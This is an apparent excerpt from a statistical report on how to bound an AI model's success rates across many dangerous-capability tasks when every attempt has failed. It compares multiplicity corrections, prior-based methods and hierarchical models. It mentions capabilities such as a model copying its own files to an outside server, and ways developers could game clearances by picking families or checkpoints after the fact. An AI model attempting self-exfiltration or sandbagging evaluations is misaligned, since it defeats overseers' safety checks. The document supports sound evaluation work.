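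After 59 failures per task, the sum of the 100 success rates is below 5.1%. No single rate can exceed the sum, so the largest is also below 5.1% (or 4.95% by the exact formula). The average is below 0.051%. Both limits follow from the bound on the sum, so they hold together, and the evaluator does not have to divide the error allowance between them.

In the earlier example of ten tasks with 30 failures each, one task could still have had a success rate of 9%. But the ten rates add up to less than 10% by the bound on the sum, so the other nine would then total less than 1%.

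Another way to reach the result is to treat one attempt at every task as a single pass through the suite, which succeeds if any of its attempts does. After 59 passes with no success, the one-task formula puts the probability of any success in a pass below 4.95%. The passes must be independent of one another, but results within a pass can be related. The 4.95% limit on each task also holds when tasks are related, and only the step from "any success" to the sum of the success rates requires tasks to be independent. Suppose the model either succeeds at all 100 tasks in a pass or fails at all of them, and that it succeeds in 4.9% of passes. It will fail 59 passes in a row with probability 5.2%, so an all-zero record does not rule this model out at the 5% level, although its success rates add up to 490%.

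### Several claims from one region

The calculation has an exact form that also allows for different numbers of attempts. Let n_i be the number of attempts at task i, and let u_i stand for −ln(1 − p_i), which is only slightly larger than p_i when p_i is small. The probability of an all-zero record is then exactly exp(−(n_1u_1 + … + n_mu_m)). It is α or more only when

n_1u_1 + n_2u_2 + … + n_mu_m ≤ ln(1/α).

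This inequality defines the region of all combinations of success rates that the record does not rule out. For two tasks tested equally often, the separate bounds allow a square of possible values for the two rates. The inequality's region is very nearly a triangle covering half of that square, and it excludes the corner where both rates are high.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) bases a rule on this region. The paper studies dangerous tasks that an AI agent has to complete as a series of milestones. The evaluator tests each milestone separately, starting the agent from a prepared state, and wants an upper limit on the probability that the agent completes the whole series within a given number of attempts. Under the paper's "fixed-count plausibility rule", the evaluator fixes the number of attempts at each milestone in advance and claims nothing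 if any attempt succeeds. If every attempt fails, the evaluator may claim any limit that holds for every combination of rates in the region.

The proof resembles Berger's. A claim can be false only if the true rates lie outside the region, and in that case an all-zero record had a probability below α. Every false claim requires this same unlikely event, so however many claims the evaluator makes, the probability that any of them is false is at most α. The evaluator can therefore report limits on the sum, the largest rate and the average together.

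The region is especially useful when harm requires success at several tasks in a row. Suppose there are four such tasks and the model has failed all 59 attempts at each. Multiplying the four separate bounds of 4.95% limits the probability of completing the sequence in one try to about 6 in a million. But within the region the four rates sum to less than 5.1%, so they cannot all be close to 5%. Their product is largest when each is 1.26%, which gives a bound of 2.5 in 100 million, about 240 times lower.

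A figure this low depends heavily on success at each milestone being independent of success at the others. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that a hidden condition might stay fixed throughout an agent's campaign and decide whether every attempt succeeds. An agent that can pass one milestone could then pass them all, so completing two would be as likely as completing one. Their guarantee therefore requires each milestone's measured success rate to be an upper bound on the chance of success in real use, whatever has happened before, including when the agent has reached the milestone by itself. They note that the evaluation does not test this assumption.

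### Drugs that must work on every endpoint

Drug trials have long used the same reasoning. An *endpoint* is an outcome that a trial measures to judge a drug. For some diseases, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a drug effective only if it improves each of two or more outcomes, which it calls *co-primary endpoints*. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of migraine, where one accepted approach is to require a drug to improve both the share of patients who are free of pain after two hours and the share who are free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. Similarly, a combination vaccine usually has to work against each germ it targets. According to the guidance, such trials have no multiplicity problem because they can succeed in only one way.

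The FDA's contrasting example is a burn treatment that might close the wound faster or reduce scarring, where either effect would be enough. The sponsor then has two chances to succeed by luck and must correct for them. A developer who clears whichever tasks show no successes is in the same position.

*Key multiplicity issues in clinical drug development* (Dmitrienko, D'Agostino and Huque, 2012) draws the same distinction, between "all-or-none" and "at-least-one" criteria. Its all-or-none example is an Alzheimer's trial in which the drug has to improve patients' scores on a cognitive test and also doctors' impressions of the patients' overall condition. The paper calls the Bonferroni correction "not appropriate" for all-or-none criteria, because the error rate it guards against has not risen.

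The chance of rejecting a drug that works does rise. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each of two independent effects, its chance of detecting both is only 64%. To restore the overall chance to about 80%, the FDA suggests enrolling enough patients for a 90% chance on each endpoint. It also advises sponsors to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints.

Some people have proposed making up for the loss by testing each endpoint at 6% or 7% instead of 5%. The FDA does not accept this because it weakens the evidence for each effect, and the drug needs to have all of them. Berger's worst case rules out a similar adjustment for AI tasks. An evaluator might make only 32 attempts at each of 100 tasks, on the grounds that the model has to fail at all of them. But if the model has a success rate of 5% on one task and zero on the rest, the chance of wrongly clearing the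 suite is then 19%.

### The chance that a harmless model passes

AI suites often have many more than two tasks, so the loss can be much more severe than in drug trials. Suppose a model cannot do any of 100 tasks, but the scoring software wrongly records a success in 0.1% of attempts. Over 5,900 attempts, the software would record about six false successes on average. The chance that it records none is 0.999^5900, or 0.3%, so the evaluator would almost never clear this harmless model. With the Bonferroni correction and 149 attempts per task, the evaluator would clear about 86 of the 100 tasks on average.

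The same is true of real successes at rates far below the tolerance. A 100-task suite has at least an 80% chance of staying all-zero only if recorded successes, real or mistaken, average fewer than about 1 in 26,000 attempts. Adding a task never lowers confidence in the claim, but it can lower the chance that the claim can be made. The rule therefore gives a developer who wants to pass a reason to propose a short list of tasks.

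Statisticians have looked for less demanding rules. Berger showed that none exists if a better result on one standard can never turn acceptance into rejection, though his result requires stricter conditions than the basic proof does. Saikali and Berger say that rules with this restriction "often have poor power", and they dropped it. They measured each result by its p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable if the product only just failed the standard. For two independent standards and α = 5%, one of their rules accepts the product when both p-values are below 5%, both are between 5% and 10%, both are between 10% and 15%, and so on up to 50%. This rule keeps the error at 5% and accepts good products more often than the simple rule.

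However, it accepts a product with p-values of 7% and 8% but rejects one with 7% and 1%, even though the second product did better. Perlman and Wu mocked this line of work in their 1999 article "The Emperor's New Tests", in which a young statistician wins a post at the imperial court by slightly enlarging the set of results that an older test accepts. The objection seems decisive for dangerous capabilities, since it would be hard to defend a rule that could lead an evaluator to withdraw a model's clearance because the model failed more often.

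### Permitting one success per task

A simpler remedy is to plan for occasional successes. Berger's proof works with any test of a single task that has an error of at most α, and the test does not have to require zero successes. Suppose the evaluator will pass a task if it shows at most one success in n attempts. At a true success rate of 5%, the probability of this is

0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1).

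If a task's success rate is 5%, the probability of at most one success in n attempts first drops below 5% at n = 93. The evaluator therefore makes 93 attempts at each task instead of 59, clears the whole suite if no task shows more than one success, and otherwise clears nothing. The claim is still that every success rate is below 5%, with 95% confidence.

The next table shows how often a harmless model passes when 0.1% of attempts produce a false success and the errors are independent.

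| Successes permitted per task | Attempts per task | Total attempts for 100 tasks | Chance of passing, 10 tasks | Chance of passing, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5,900 | 55% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 93 | 9,300 | 96% | 67% |
| 2 | 124 | 12,400 | 99.7% | 97% |

Even with two successes permitted per task, the suite takes fewer attempts than the 14,900 the Bonferroni correction needs with none permitted. But permitting successes works only if scoring errors are rare. If they occur in 0.5% of attempts, a harmless model has a 0.03% chance of passing 100 tasks with one success permitted on each.

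A permitted success may also be real. One real success in 93 attempts is compatible with a rate below 5%, but on some tasks, such as copying the model's own files to an outside server, a developer may find even one success alarming. Because the proof allows a different test for each task, the evaluator can permit no successes in 59 attempts on those tasks and one success in 93 attempts on the others.

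The evaluator must choose these numbers before the evaluation starts, because adding attempts after seeing a success gives a capable model a second chance to pass. Suppose the evaluator runs 59 attempts per task, adds another 34 only where a task has shown exactly one success, and passes the task if the extra attempts all fail. At a true success rate of 5%, a task would pass at the first stage with probability 4.85% and at the second with probability 2.6%, so the total error would be about 7.5%.

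## Third view: leave each task's bound uncorrected

The Bonferroni correction and the all-or-nothing rule both limit the chance of any false claim across a list of tasks. Many epidemiologists, who often look for links between a disease and dozens of possible causes, think researchers should not count errors across a list. Rothman (1990) made the best-known case for this in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, and Perneger (1998) presented it to a wider medical audience in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*. On their view, an evaluator who has seen 59 failures on each of 20 tasks should report an uncorrected bound of 4.95% for each task. The Bonferroni correction would raise every bound to 9.7%.

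### Evidence about one task

Rothman pointed out that a test with a 5% chance of error keeps that chance "whether one or one billion are examined", so errors increase only because there are more tests. Perneger thought correction led to absurd results. For example, the same red-cell volume might count as abnormally low if the doctor ordered only that test, but as normal if the doctor had also ordered a platelet count.

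The same thing can happen with capability tasks. If password theft is the only task, 59 failures clear it at a tolerance of 5%. If the evaluator also tests self-copying and corrects for two tasks, the bound for password theft rises to 6.1%, and the 59 failures no longer clear it even though nothing about those attempts has changed.

Perneger is right about the evidence, but the correction is meant to control how often a decision rule goes wrong over many repetitions. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, explain that statisticians use the same number to measure both this error rate and the evidence in one dataset. Only the error rate depends on how many tests there are.

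Their example is a study that compared a cancer drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The strongest result was for the Karnofsky index, a measure of how well patients function, with a p-value of 0.007. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by ten, giving 0.07, which is not significant at the 5% level. If the researchers had declared beforehand that the index was their main interest, they could have used 0.007, even without a good reason for choosing it. Suppose they made no such declaration, but another group that studies only this index asks for the data. That group could apparently call the result significant. But if the first group had contacted the second because the index gave the best result, the correction would seem necessary again.

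A security team that asks for the password-theft result before anyone has seen it is in the same position as the group that asked for the data, so it can use the 3/n bound uncorrected, but a reader who searches the list for reassuring results cannot. Suppose the true success rate is 5% on all 20 tasks and results are independent. The security team would see a misleading run of 59 failures in 4.85% of repetitions, while the other reader would find at least one in 63%. Perneger partly accepts this, since he would allow a correction in a few situations, including a search for associations without hypotheses set in advance.

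### What each kind of error costs

Rothman also argued that correction reduces the number of false findings but makes researchers miss more real ones. He thought routine correction assumed a "universal null hypothesis", in which chance is the first explanation for everything observed, and that this contradicted the basic premise of empirical research. In *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* (2014), he added that it is absurd to reduce one kind of error by increasing the other without estimating how common and how harmful each is.

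In capability testing, the consequences of false and missed findings are largely reversed. An epidemiologist's false finding is often a spurious link that later studies can check, while a missed finding may be a real hazard. An evaluator's finding is that the success rate is below the tolerance, so a false finding hides a hazard by wrongly clearing the model, and a missed finding fails to clear a model that cannot do the task. Rothman encouraged scientists to explore leads that might turn out to be wrong, but this works only if someone follows them up, and a clearance gives people a reason to stop looking. By his own standard of comparing the consequences of each error, correction looks worthwhile when a release decision depends on the claims.

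The universal null hypothesis here is that the model's success rate is at or above the tolerance on every task, which is implausible for a weak model. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that correction can be justified without this assumption, because two true null hypotheses (here, two tasks with a success rate at the tolerance) are enough to roughly double the error rate.

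Frane's answer to missed findings is to collect more data. An evaluator who corrects for 20 tasks cannot clear any of them with 59 attempts per task, even if the model has no chance of success, but can with 117. Even if 0.1% of attempts produce a false success, the evaluator clears a harmless task 89% of the time with 117 attempts, compared with 94% under the uncorrected rule with 59.

An evaluator can often run more attempts, whereas an epidemiologist usually cannot add patients to a finished study. But if each attempt takes days of computing, the evaluator may be unable to run more. Frane advises researchers in that position to make no firm claims until they can run a larger study.

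### Confirmatory and exploratory results

Bender and Lange (2001), in *Adjusting for multiple testing*, think the main arguments against correction rest on misunderstandings of the statistics. They agree that a researcher who wants to control only the error of each test does not need correction. They require it in *confirmatory* studies, which reach a final decision by testing hypotheses stated in advance. In *exploratory* studies, researchers may omit it if they label the results as exploratory, but they then need a new study to confirm those results.

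A first run through new tasks, to see which deserve more attempts, is exploratory, while a safety case for releasing a model is confirmatory. Perneger accepted corrections for repeated decisions, such as a factory's decision to reject a batch of light bulbs when a sample contains too many defects. If the factory took 20 samples from each batch and rejected the batch when any one failed, it would reject too many good batches, and a correction would fix this. He objected only to using corrections to judge the evidence from a single study. A developer that applies the same clearing rule to each new model makes repeated decisions much as the factory does, so Perneger's account also supports a correction in the safety case.

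Bender and Lange ask for correction somewhat too often. They want it whenever several results lead to one conclusion, including the conclusion that all three new treatments in a trial differ from the standard one. Berger proved that uncorrected tests are enough for this conclusion if the researchers claim nothing unless all three tests pass. Frane exempts such cases from correction.

Their rule may also be easy to evade. Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026), in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, imagine a company that tests three doses of a drug and gets a significant result only for the third. The company says it drew three separate conclusions and so needs no correction, then proposes to market the third dose. A developer could similarly describe 20 clearances as 20 separate claims, then release the model based on all 20.

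Hoffmann and colleagues would require a correction if and only if authors emphasize some results because of their small p-values. The correction should then cover all the results they selected from. By this standard, an evaluator may print a table of 20 uncorrected bounds and treat them alike, but may not pick out the tasks with bounds below 5% and announce that the model cannot do them.

### Which results belong to one family

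Perneger asked whether a correction should count tests that researchers ran but never published, tests in other papers from the same study, or every test an investigator has run in a lifetime, and said that no statistical theory provides the answer. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (Lazic, 2021) describes how arbitrary the usual choices are in biology. In an experiment with two genotypes and three doses, researchers often correct for comparisons between doses. If they measure 20,000 genes in the same experiment, they usually correct across the genes for one comparison and ignore the others.

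AI evaluators have similar freedom. Suppose they test 20 tasks with three agent set-ups (different prompts and tools around the model) and four *checkpoints* (versions of the model saved during training). This gives 20 × 3 × 4 = 240 records. Using all 240 records as the family, instead of the 20 tasks, raises the Bonferroni numerator, ln(m/α), from 5.99 to 8.48. The family is twelve times as large, but the number of attempts needed per record rises by only about 41%.

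The table shows several families the evaluators could choose, with the tolerance and the family-wise error rate both at 5%.

| Claims the evaluators want to make | Records in the family | Attempts per record |
|---|---|---|
| One named task, one set-up, one checkpoint | 1 | 59 |
| One named task, a separate claim for each set-up, one checkpoint | 3 | 80 |
| Each of 20 tasks, one set-up, one checkpoint | 20 | 117 |
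| Each of 20 tasks, a separate claim for each set-up, one checkpoint | 60 | 139 |
| A separate claim for every task, set-up and checkpoint | 240 | 166 |

Even correcting for 100,000 records over a lifetime would require only 283 attempts per record, less than five times the number for a single task. Bender and Lange counted 298 p-values in four papers on a large British diabetes trial, and thought the Bonferroni correction would leave too little power to detect any true effect. For 298 capability records, the same correction would require 170 attempts per record, which may be expensive but is possible.

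Frane calls the choice of family "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary". In an evaluation, it should depend on the claim being made. All four checkpoints belong in the family if the developer will release whichever looks safest, but only the last belongs if the developer always planned to release that one. Suppose the true success rate on one task is 5% for every checkpoint and set-up. If each of the 12 combinations gets 59 attempts and the results are independent, there is a 45% chance that at least one combination shows no successes. A developer free to report only the best of the 12 could therefore often report zero successes.

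An attacker can choose whichever set-up works best, so the developer usually wants to claim that the model's success rate is below 5% under all three. It can apply the all-or-nothing rule within each task, clearing the task only if all three set-ups show no successes. The correction then needs to cover only the 20 tasks, so each record needs 117 attempts instead of the 139 in the table.

The evaluators must fix the family before they see the results, because otherwise they can shrink it until the claims pass. Suppose they make 90 attempts at each of 20 tasks and all fail. With a family of 20, the bound is 6.4%, which is too high to clear any task at a tolerance of 5%. But 90 attempts are enough for a family of five, so the evaluators could clear all 20 tasks by dividing them into four families of five. If the true rate were 5% on every task, this division would give an 18% chance of at least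 one false clearance, assuming independent results. Dividing the tasks into 20 families of one gives the uncorrected rule.

People can do this without intending to cheat. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that researchers can have a multiple-comparisons problem even if they run only one analysis, because they might have chosen a different one had the data been different. For example, an evaluator might see successes on self-copying tasks and sincerely conclude that the network attacks were always the important part of the suite. Writing down the tasks, set-ups, checkpoints and claims beforehand prevents this. It also means that testing a new checkpoint later does not change the bounds already published for an old one.

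### What to disclose with uncorrected bounds

Perneger thought that researchers could usually deal with multiple tests by describing which ones they had run and why. This works well for all-zero records, because readers can calculate the correction from the numbers of attempts and records. For example, after 59 failures on each, a reader who needs simultaneous bounds for all 240 records gets 13.4% for each one, compared with 9.7% for 20 records.

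The report therefore has to give the number of attempts at each task and list every task the evaluators tried, including any they left out of the results. It should also name the set-ups and checkpoints and say when the evaluators fixed the list. Suppose they tried 40 tasks and reported only the 20 with no successes. Correcting for 20 tasks instead of 40 would lower each bound only slightly, from 10.7% to 9.7%. The much bigger problem is that readers would not learn that the model had succeeded on the other 20 tasks.

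The report should also give the expected number of false clearances, which Lazic calls the per-family error rate. If the evaluators test each of m tasks with an error allowance of α, this number is at most mα. With an allowance of 5%, the limit is 1 for 20 tasks and 12 for 240 records. If every true success rate is exactly at the tolerance, the expected number comes close to the limit. With 59 attempts each, it is 0.97 for 20 tasks and 11.6 for 240 records. The limit holds whether or not the results are independent, because expected values add either way.

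The expected number of false clearances, one, is an average over many repetitions, including those in which some tasks show successes and the evaluators clear the rest. It does not mean that one of the 20 clearances in an all-zero record is probably false.

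## Fourth view: start from prior probabilities of capability

A decision-maker with a single record of failures usually wants to know the probability, given those failures, that the model can do at least one of the tasks. As with a single task, the answer depends on *prior probabilities*, which are how likely the evaluator thought each capability was before any attempts. Bayes' rule combines these priors with the record to give a *posterior probability*. On this view, the evaluator does not correct for the number of tasks, and whether a longer list makes it harder to clear the model depends entirely on the priors.

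### Two possible success rates

Suppose each task is either *within reach*, meaning that the model's success rate on it is exactly 5%, or out of reach, with a rate of zero. The evaluator gives each task a 10% prior probability of being within reach. If a task is out of reach, 59 failures are certain. If it is within reach, their probability is 0.95^59, or 4.85%. After 59 failures on one task, the probability that it is within reach is therefore

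(0.1 × 0.0485) / (0.1 × 0.0485 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.54%.

If 100 such tasks are independent, evidence about one doesn't change the probabilities for the others. After 59 failures on every task, each has a 0.54% chance of being within reach, but the chance that at least one is within reach is 1 − (1 − 0.0054)^100, or 42%. The failures were still very informative, since they lowered this chance from 1 − 0.9^100, or 99.997%, and lowered the expected number of tasks within reach from ten to about half a task.

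With 149 attempts per task, the chance that at least one of the 100 is within reach falls back to 0.53%. The Bonferroni correction also asked for 149 attempts, and this is no accident. When the posterior probability for the whole suite is small, it is close to

m × (prior odds) × (1 − δ)^n,

where the prior odds here are 1 to 9. The Bonferroni check uses the same product without the odds, so the number of attempts per task again grows with the logarithm of m.

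An evaluator who wants at most a 5% posterior chance that any task is within reach needs 15 attempts for one task, 60 per task for 10 tasks, 105 per task for 100 and 150 per task for 1,000. Each figure is 44 attempts below the Bonferroni number because the evaluator started out believing that each task was probably out of reach.

### How the prior treats a longer list

Suppose the evaluator instead gives a 10% prior probability that *at least one* of the 100 tasks is within reach. If so, at least one task has a rate of 5%, and the chance of 59 failures on every task is at most 4.85%. (The all-or-nothing rule uses the same step.) If no task is within reach, an all-zero record is certain. The posterior probability that at least one task is within reach is therefore at most 0.54%, the same as for one task. This bound holds for any number of tasks, however they are related, so it no longer grows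 with the length of the list.

A drawback of fixing the total is that each task's prior shrinks as the list grows. If 100 tasks share the 10% equally, password theft gets about 0.1%, though it had the full 10% when it was the only task. That makes sense if the tasks are variants of one feat, because the evaluator has only divided a single uncertainty, but it makes little sense if they are 100 unrelated skills that each seemed 10% likely on its own. A developer who wants to pass also has a reason to prefer the fixed total, because adding irrelevant tasks lowers the priors of the relevant ones.

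In the lecture *Multiplicity Control and Model Prior Probabilities*, Jim Berger (2012) argues that Bayesian analysis deals with multiplicity only through prior probabilities. Giving each hypothesis an independent 50% prior seems neutral, but it provides no adjustment for multiplicity. It also implies that the probability of all m effects being absent is 2^(−m), which is nearly zero when m is large.

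He suggests fixing this by treating the proportion of real effects as unknown and estimating it from the data. In his example of HIV vaccine trials, the third trial alone leaves a 20% probability that the vaccine does nothing. Including the two earlier failures raises this to 29%. By the same logic, failures on 99 other tasks should lower an evaluator's estimate of the chance that the model can do the hundredth.

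For capability tasks, let x be the unknown proportion within reach, and let L be 0.95^n, the chance that a task within reach shows no success. Given x, an all-zero record has probability (1 − x(1 − L))^m, and the probability that nothing is within reach is (1 − x)^m. If every x from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, averaging both expressions over x and dividing gives

P(at least one task within reach | all-zero record) = (L − L^(m+1)) / (1 − L^(m+1)).

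This is always less than L. After 59 failures per task it never exceeds 4.85%, even though the prior chance that at least one of 100 tasks is within reach is 99%.

The next table compares three priors after 59 failures on every task. Each prior gives a one-task suite a 10% chance of being within reach. In the middle column, x has density 9(1 − x)^8 and a mean of 10%.

| Tasks | Independent, 10% each | Shared unknown proportion, averaging 10% | Total fixed at 10%, at most one within reach |
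|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54% | 0.54% | 0.54% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 2.7% | 0.54% |
| 100 | 42% | 4.5% | 0.54% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 4.8% | 0.54% |

The all-zero record is also evidence for the shared prior over the independent one. For 100 tasks, such a record had a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the independent prior and 8.6% under the shared prior. Someone who had thought the two priors equally plausible should now favour the shared one by about 1,900 to 1. So the 42% is right for an evaluator who is certain that the tasks are independent and that 10% is correct for each, but it seems hard to stay certain of that after seeing the record.

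### Uniform priors and the Šidák bound

The two-point model is a simplification, since real success rates can take any value. A common default is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures, the posterior probability that p_i is at most u is then 1 − (1 − u)^(n+1). If the priors for the m tasks are independent, the probability that *all* the rates are at most u is

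(1 − (1 − u)^(n+1))^m.

Setting this equal to 1 − α and solving for u gives

u = 1 − [1 − (1 − α)^(1/m)]^(1/(n+1)).

The expression in square brackets is the Šidák allowance, so this is the Šidák bound with n + 1 in place of n. The uniform prior has the same effect as one extra failed attempt at each task. For 100 tasks with 59 failures each, the posterior bound on the largest rate is 11.9%, compared with 12.0% for Šidák and 12.1% for Bonferroni, so independent uniform priors give almost the same result as the first view.

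The all-or-nothing rule gives 95% confidence from the same data that every success rate is below 5%, but under independent uniform priors the posterior probability that every rate is below 5% is 0.9%.

The 0.9% depends heavily on the uniform prior. That prior gives each rate a 5% chance of being below 5%, so with 100 independent rates, the suite claim has a prior probability of 0.05^100, or about 1 in 10^130. The failures raised this enormously, to 0.9%, but the claim is still improbable.

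Even with a reasonable prior, the two methods can disagree because they divide by different totals. Suppose an evaluator tests ten million models, and each model has an independent 10% chance of being able to do each of the 100 tasks. About 266 of the models can do none of the tasks, so they fail every attempt. Another 189 can do at least one task but happen to fail every attempt. The rule clears all 455. Its 189 false clearances in ten million evaluations are far fewer than the 5% it permits, but they make up 42% of the models it cleared.

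Both calculations are correct, but they diverge here because harmless models are so rare. If nine million of the ten million models had no task within reach and the rest had exactly one, the rule would clear about 9.05 million models, 48,500 of them (0.54%) wrongly.

### Which priors fit the Bonferroni correction

Westfall, Johnson and Utts (1997), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Bonferroni Adjustment*, looked for priors that would lead a Bayesian to roughly the same decisions as the Bonferroni correction. The correction fits a prior in which the probability that *all* the null hypotheses are true stays fixed, for instance at 50%, however many hypotheses there are. If the priors for the individual hypotheses are well calibrated, no adjustment is necessary. In the two-point example, a security team that cares only about password theft can likewise use 0.54% whether the suite has one independent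 task or 100.

In most research, the null hypothesis is that some effect is absent. Holding the probability of no effects at 50% leaves 50% to divide among all the possible effects, which is a fixed-total prior. Jim Berger illustrates how strict this prior can be with a search for the Higgs boson across 1,000 energy channels, where one channel shows a signal three standard deviations above the background. The signal has a 96% probability of being real if that channel is judged alone with even prior odds, but about 2% if the prior is divided among all 1,000 channels.

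For clearing tasks, the direction is reversed, because the null hypothesis is that a task *is* within reach. A constant 50% chance that every null is true means a 50% chance that the model can do all 100 tasks. If the tasks are independent, each needs a prior probability of 0.5^(1/100), or 99.3%, of being within reach. In the two-point model, 149 failures then leave a 6.5% chance that any particular task is within reach, compared with 4.6% for a single task with a 50% prior after 59 failures. The extra attempts that the Bonferroni correction requires therefore roughly offset the higher prior probability that each task is within reach as the list grows.

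Few people testing a weak model would hold such a prior. The fixed-total prior makes a physicist slower to announce a particle, but it makes an evaluator quicker to announce that a model is harmless, because the evaluator is announcing an absence. The Bonferroni correction's guarantee about error rates still holds, since it needs no prior, but the Bayesian argument for the correction in the research literature gives little support to using it to clear models.

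### The trouble with cautious priors

Winkler and colleagues argue that a uniform prior is neither neutral nor safe when there are no successes, though an evaluator might choose it to avoid arguments about priors. It puts half its probability on rates above 50%, which would be absurd for a serious reaction to a contrast agent. Statisticians use several other priors that are also meant to be uninformative, and these give widely different results when there are no successes. Among the symmetric priors that Winkler and colleagues compare, the 95% posterior limit after ten failures ranges from nearly zero to 23.8%.

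They prefer a prior that expresses what people know. For the new contrast agent, they suppose an average risk equal to the old agent's 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. This prior carries about as much weight as data on 28 patients. After 167 patients with no reactions, the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. When they keep the same average and vary the weight from 1 to 5,000 patients, the limit changes a good deal but never exceeds 0.4%.

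For Smith's daughter, combining a prior based on medical advice with the earlier negatives gave a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 for the test. The chance that she had the disorder was then 5.3%, almost three times the figure from the rule-of-three bound. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should be "candid" about each input rather than build caution into it.

Similarly, when an evaluator compares two versions of a model, a more cautious estimate of the old version's success rate can make the new version's success look less alarming. Suppose the old version failed all 59 attempts at a task and the new one succeeds in at least one of ten attempts. If the evaluator takes the old version's rate to be its upper bound of 4.95%, the chance of such a result without any improvement is 40%. If the evaluator instead starts with a uniform prior and accounts for the full range of rates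 still possible after the 59 failures, the chance is 14%. Under the two-point prior, it is 0.2%.

### Letting tasks inform one another

The shared unknown proportion is a simple case of a *hierarchical model*, which treats the tasks' success rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's centre and spread along with the rates. Results on one task then affect the estimates for the others, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. The model pulls the estimates close together if the tasks seem alike, but changes them little if the tasks seem to differ greatly.

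Drug safety researchers adopted this approach early because a trial may record hundreds of rare side effects. Berry and Berry (2004) grouped side effects by the body system they affect and used the data on each one to help estimate the others in its group. In *Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Study Safety Issues*, DuMouchel (2012) used a similar method for medically related problems, so that they "borrow strength" from one another when each has occurred only a few times.

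Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) make the boldest claim for these models in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, arguing that the multiple-comparisons problem can disappear entirely when viewed from this perspective. In a 2008 draft, Gelman and colleagues explain that classical corrections leave each estimate unchanged and widen its interval, whereas partial pooling moves the estimates towards each other. An extreme result that arose by chance therefore shrinks towards the rest. They expect the largest gains where the groups differ little, which is also where false differences are most likely.

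The claim depends on the model being right. *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) states that its probabilities are averages that assume a correct prior and a correct model of the data. Ecologists have been more hesitant. Ogle et al. (2019) report that pooling may leave little to worry about, but that hierarchical Bayesian analysis still has no clear procedure for handling multiplicity. Gelman later said that "now I spend lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons" (*Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations*, 2014). By then he was writing with Loken about researchers whose choice of analysis depends on the data, a problem that pooling does not address.

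The UK AI Security Institute has applied the approach to AI evaluation. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a software package for fitting hierarchical models to test results, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. They say that users don't need to adjust for multiple comparisons, because one statistical model estimates all the quantities together. One example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, where each AI model attempted each task about ten times. On most tasks, an AI model either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model fitted this pattern poorly. A *beta-binomial* model, which lets each task have its own success rate, fitted it better.

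*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with methods that resample the data. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters of results. This stability is useful, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy when data are scarce, because a strong prior also keeps estimates steady.

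Arawjo finds Bayesian methods attractive for small samples, partly because practitioners already misread confidence intervals as posterior probabilities. However, Arawjo limited evalstats to non-Bayesian methods and left a Bayesian version for later.

### What pooling can learn from zeros alone

In GAIA, some tasks had ten successes and others had none, so the data showed how much the tasks differed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates noise between runs from real differences between tasks. An all-zero record shows neither kind of variation.

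Consider 100 tasks with ten failed attempts each, and two possible populations that the tasks might come from:

| | All tasks alike | A few very different |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 1 in 3,000 on every task | 10% on 1 task in 200, zero on the rest |
| Chance of an all-zero record | 72% | 72% |
| Chance, after that record, that some task has a rate above 5% | 0% | 16% |

The record is equally probable under both populations, so it cannot shift an evaluator's belief from one to the other. Yet the suite claim is certain under one and has a 16% chance of being false under the other. Someone who assumes that tasks differ little will get a reassuring answer from a hierarchical model because of that assumption. More attempts at each task would help, because even the rare tasks the AI is capable of would then almost always show a success.

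The published HiBayES priors illustrate how much the assumed variation between tasks can matter. They apply to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For the GAIA tasks, the prior gives a 95% chance that the standard deviation of the task effects is below about 1. For the domains in the coding and reasoning example, the corresponding limit is 0.2. If the GAIA task effects were the only source of variation between tasks, with a standard deviation of 1, and a typical success rate were 0.1%, a task with a 10% rate would be nearly five standard deviations above the typical task. The beta-binomial version allows for more variation through a further parameter, but an all-zero record provides little information about that parameter either.

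The prior for the centre has the opposite effect. In the coding and reasoning example, it gives only about a 0.5% chance that the overall success rate is below 5%. This was harmless there because thousands of answers outweighed the prior, but the same prior would poorly describe a weak model facing dangerous tasks. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the priors before using them, which should expose this problem. They also point out that stating a prior openly lets others criticize it.

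They suggest basing priors on earlier evaluations, including those of models from the same developer. This needs some care for a dangerous capability, since evaluators test a new model because it may be able to do what its predecessors could not. Earlier evaluations are probably a better guide to how much success rates vary across tasks than to how high they are. If the earlier models that began to succeed did so on one or two tasks long before the rest, the evaluator should assume that the new model's success rates also vary widely, even though it has not succeeded on any task.

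## What may be claimed when some tasks succeed

A developer whose model succeeds at some dangerous tasks may still want to make claims about the others. For example, the developer might add safeguards for the capabilities the model has and argue that the model is too weak to need them elsewhere. The four views disagree most about this kind of *mixed record*, where some tasks show successes and others show none.

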